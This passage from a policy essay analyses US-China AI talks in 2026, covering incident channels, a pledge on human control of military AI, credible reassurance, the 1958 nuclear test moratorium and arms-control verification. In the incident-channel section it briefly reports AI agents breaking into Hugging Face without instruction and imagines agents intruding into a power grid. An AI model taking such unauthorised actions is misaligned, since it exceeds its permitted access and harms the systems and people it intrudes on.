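Each government also has to show that it can control its own developers. In early September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles for AI talks, which the Center for American Progress interprets as Beijing's conditions. The principles were that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should prove its rules bind its own companies before asking China to accept any.

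The Center thinks the United States has largely met the second condition. The Trump administration kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. But it did so under a framework that it won't publish. Although this framework can restrain American companies, it can't reassure a foreign government that has never read it. The framework also exempts Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

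Those models also weaken China's credibility. Beijing can't recall a model after its release, so a promise to limit capabilities would mean little unless officials checked models before companies published them. Beijing probably has more power than Washington to make its labs stop, but it could use the same power to make a lab continue in secret.

### What the two governments have agreed

On 8 September, Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government in a stag hunt might sincerely reason this way, because it would prefer to pause if it expected its rival to pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma the reasoning would be only an excuse, because the government would prefer to race whatever its rival did. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change the American position. Either way, Bessent's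 statement gave Beijing reason to expect the United States to race.

China doesn't seem to have offered a pause either. The closest thing is a Chinese proposal, which the Center quotes, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later in September. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, they agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the White House's version, which describes a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "SI" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White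 House said both sides had agreed to use it. The accounts otherwise match closely, but they leave open what counts as an incident.

According to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, a foreign reporter at a briefing in Beijing on 28 September suggested that the US–China AI dialogue was a narrow, American kind of arrangement, while China had always wanted broader rules. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should play the central role, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. He also called the talks part of building a stable relationship between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

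Chinese officials link AI to American efforts to hold China back. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that on 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked for more cooperation on AI and less use of security as a reason to restrict it. Three days later a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. The ministry answered that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups in AI, according to 曾's report for the China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

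The next round of the dialogue was due by November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. If the two sides met then, neither seems to have announced a result. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared rules on that could lead to a capability limit.

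Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

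In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced it in a statement and the official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military action but is harder to rely on, because only one side has described it in detail. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

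| Measure | What it does | Does it limit compute or capability? |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel (September)** | Opens communication | No |
| **AI dialogue (September)** | Opens communication | No |
| **Human control of military AI (November)** | Limits how armed forces use AI, by Bessent's account | No |
| **American chip controls (November)** | Restrict China's access to compute | Yes, but the United States imposes them on China and promises nothing in return |

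At the Shenzhen summit, Trump declared that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards, he said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). From these remarks, Chinese officials could predict either that the United States would accept some regulation or that it would oppose it.

### What an incident channel could add

A channel for reporting AI incidents to each other could give the two governments some of the shared knowledge that a limit on AI would need, though it wouldn't itself limit either side's AI. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. The work would probably need dedicated technical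 staff, who would get to know their counterparts.

A channel could also stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid without being told to, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. An early warning from Washington would be more convincing than an explanation given after Beijing had traced the intrusion.

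Each warning is also evidence of honesty, because the recipient can often check it against what it finds in its own networks. Suppose A is 40 percent sure that B is honest about its incidents, and that an honest government would report a given incident 90 percent of the time and a secretive one 45 percent. An accurate report from B raises A's confidence to 57 percent, and a second raises it to 73 percent. But if A then discovers an incident that B concealed, its confidence falls to 33 percent.

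Honest accident reports wouldn't prove that a government was restraining its AI development, because one that planned a secret breakout might report every accident to look trustworthy. The reports would be more useful as evidence of AI's dangers, since the side that worries less about AI decides whether an agreement is possible. If the two governments published a joint account of each serious incident, they would have the same evidence, and each would know that the other had accepted it. The Center for American Progress wants the United States to start with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, where Chinese officials could ask questions.

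Governments don't always use their hotlines. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined. Regular technical exchanges might survive a crisis better than a hotline that leaders use only when tensions are already high.

### How a leader could show restraint

A country that is behind in AI has to worry about what the leader will do with its advantage. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This promise differs from a promise to slow down, because its purpose is to keep a frightened rival from starting a war before the United States gets too far ahead. It could also make a slowdown easier, because a country that has less to fear from losing the race needs less assurance before it stops.

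They distinguish four kinds of cost that a government can use to make its promise believable.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, if it breaks the promise | Reputation lost after a public vow |
| **Sunk** | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| **Installment** | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base |
| **Reducible** | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Assets held in escrow |

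Sunk and installment costs are poor evidence of restraint here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a war is worth 10 to the United States, and that an aggressive American government would gain another 20 by later using AI to dominate its rivals. Being believed is then worth 10 to a restrained government and 30 to an aggressive one, so an aggressive government would spend whatever a restrained one would to prove itself. But a deposit of more than 20, which the United States would lose only by breaking its promise, would make domination unprofitable even for an aggressive government.

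Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. AI might make the United States so rich that a sum which looks enormous today would later seem trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might also care little about its reputation. Patell and Guest add a type shift problem, in which the people in power, or their aims, change once domination becomes possible. A promise from Trump is therefore weak evidence of what a president who takes office in 2029 with much stronger AI would do.

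A more ambitious option is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make domination impossible. American developers could build models that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no unrestricted models were hidden somewhere. A restricted model might also invent a technology that the armed forces could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same restrictions. The guarantee amounts to a very strict capability limit, so it is at least as hard to verify as any other.

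Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain about the threat. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent. If American reassurances cut the 40 percent to 20 percent, the overall danger falls to 5 percent. If China would start a war at 8 percent, this could be enough to prevent it, even though China still wouldn't trust the United States.

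On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, offered a reassurance of this sort, saying the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but would insist on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Such reassurances are easy to give, and the new chip controls were only two weeks old. Patell and Guest still see some value in repeating them, because regular contact gives a rival a chance to notice if American aims change. In November, defence officials from the two countries held two rounds of talks on crises and unsafe encounters.

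### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain once stopped testing nuclear weapons by relying on parallel promises, without a treaty or inspectors. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop but might resume if the others continued, which they did. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on a network of monitoring posts that they thought could detect most explosions of five kilotons or more.

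President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to test before that date, and the Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but that it would still not test for the time being. None of the three tested another bomb for almost three years.

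The promises held partly because large tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect from abroad. Underground tests were harder to detect, and new American data soon suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling them apart from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year to suspicious sites, but the United States wanted about twenty. American scientists also secretly ran about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government had decided not to count as tests.

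At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test as long as the Western powers didn't. In February 1960 France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests among its reasons. It set off a bomb two days later and more than 50 within about two months, including the largest ever detonated.

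The Soviet Union must have been preparing for some time before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. That spring, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". The 1963 treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned only the tests that each could detect from a distance, and left underground testing unlimited.

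Two countries that paused AI training on each other's word could face the same problem. Satellites might help show that a large data centre was idle, but not that engineers were planning the next training run or stockpiling chips for it. The side that had prepared could restart at full speed, as the Soviet Union did, while the other was still reassembling its teams. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting both sides prepare openly, or by requiring several months' notice of a restart.

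### Whether to prepare verification now

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the think tank NIPP, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement with China. They expect China to cheat, and think a country that is behind would benefit from speeding up while others slow down. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without changing in any way an inspector could see. (They note that Claude wrote most of this part of the paper.) They would rather deny China chips, tools and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible.

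The example of the legal brief is a good argument against limits on how people use models, but a weaker one against a compute cap, because inspectors would count chips and operations regardless of how people later used the model. Under a cap, China would gain on the United States only if it cheated successfully.

Some of their evidence also counts against their plan. They describe alleged fraud over where servers containing restricted chips were going, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States can't keep track of its chips, some will get past its export controls too. But evasion of a treaty would be worse for Washington because it could leave the United States behind, whereas export controls still slow China down even if some chips get through.

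They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, but they also say that the other countries knew about these and lacked the will to respond. Better inspections wouldn't have helped, but a response agreed in advance might have. The record of arms control is also more mixed than they suggest. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors checked the elimination of 1,846 Soviet missiles, and Soviet inspectors checked that of 846 American ones. Russia later broke the treaty and the United States left it in 2019, but by then it had kept both countries' medium-range missiles out of Europe for most of three decades.

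The Institute for Progress' plan for shared test sites and a verifiable data centre doesn't require trusting China. If the verification methods fail there, sceptics will have better evidence, and if they work, American negotiators will know what to demand. The United States could also more easily test Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause, by offering a pause with specific checks and seeing whether China refused.

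Preparation has limits. The Geneva experts of 1958 agreed on a monitoring system before the negotiations began, but new data undermined it within months and the two governments never agreed on inspections. A test site in the United States would also reveal little about hidden clusters in China. Preparation is still useful because verification equipment could take years to develop, while an accident could make both governments want a pause within days. If the equipment isn't ready, they will have to either keep racing or trust each other to stop.
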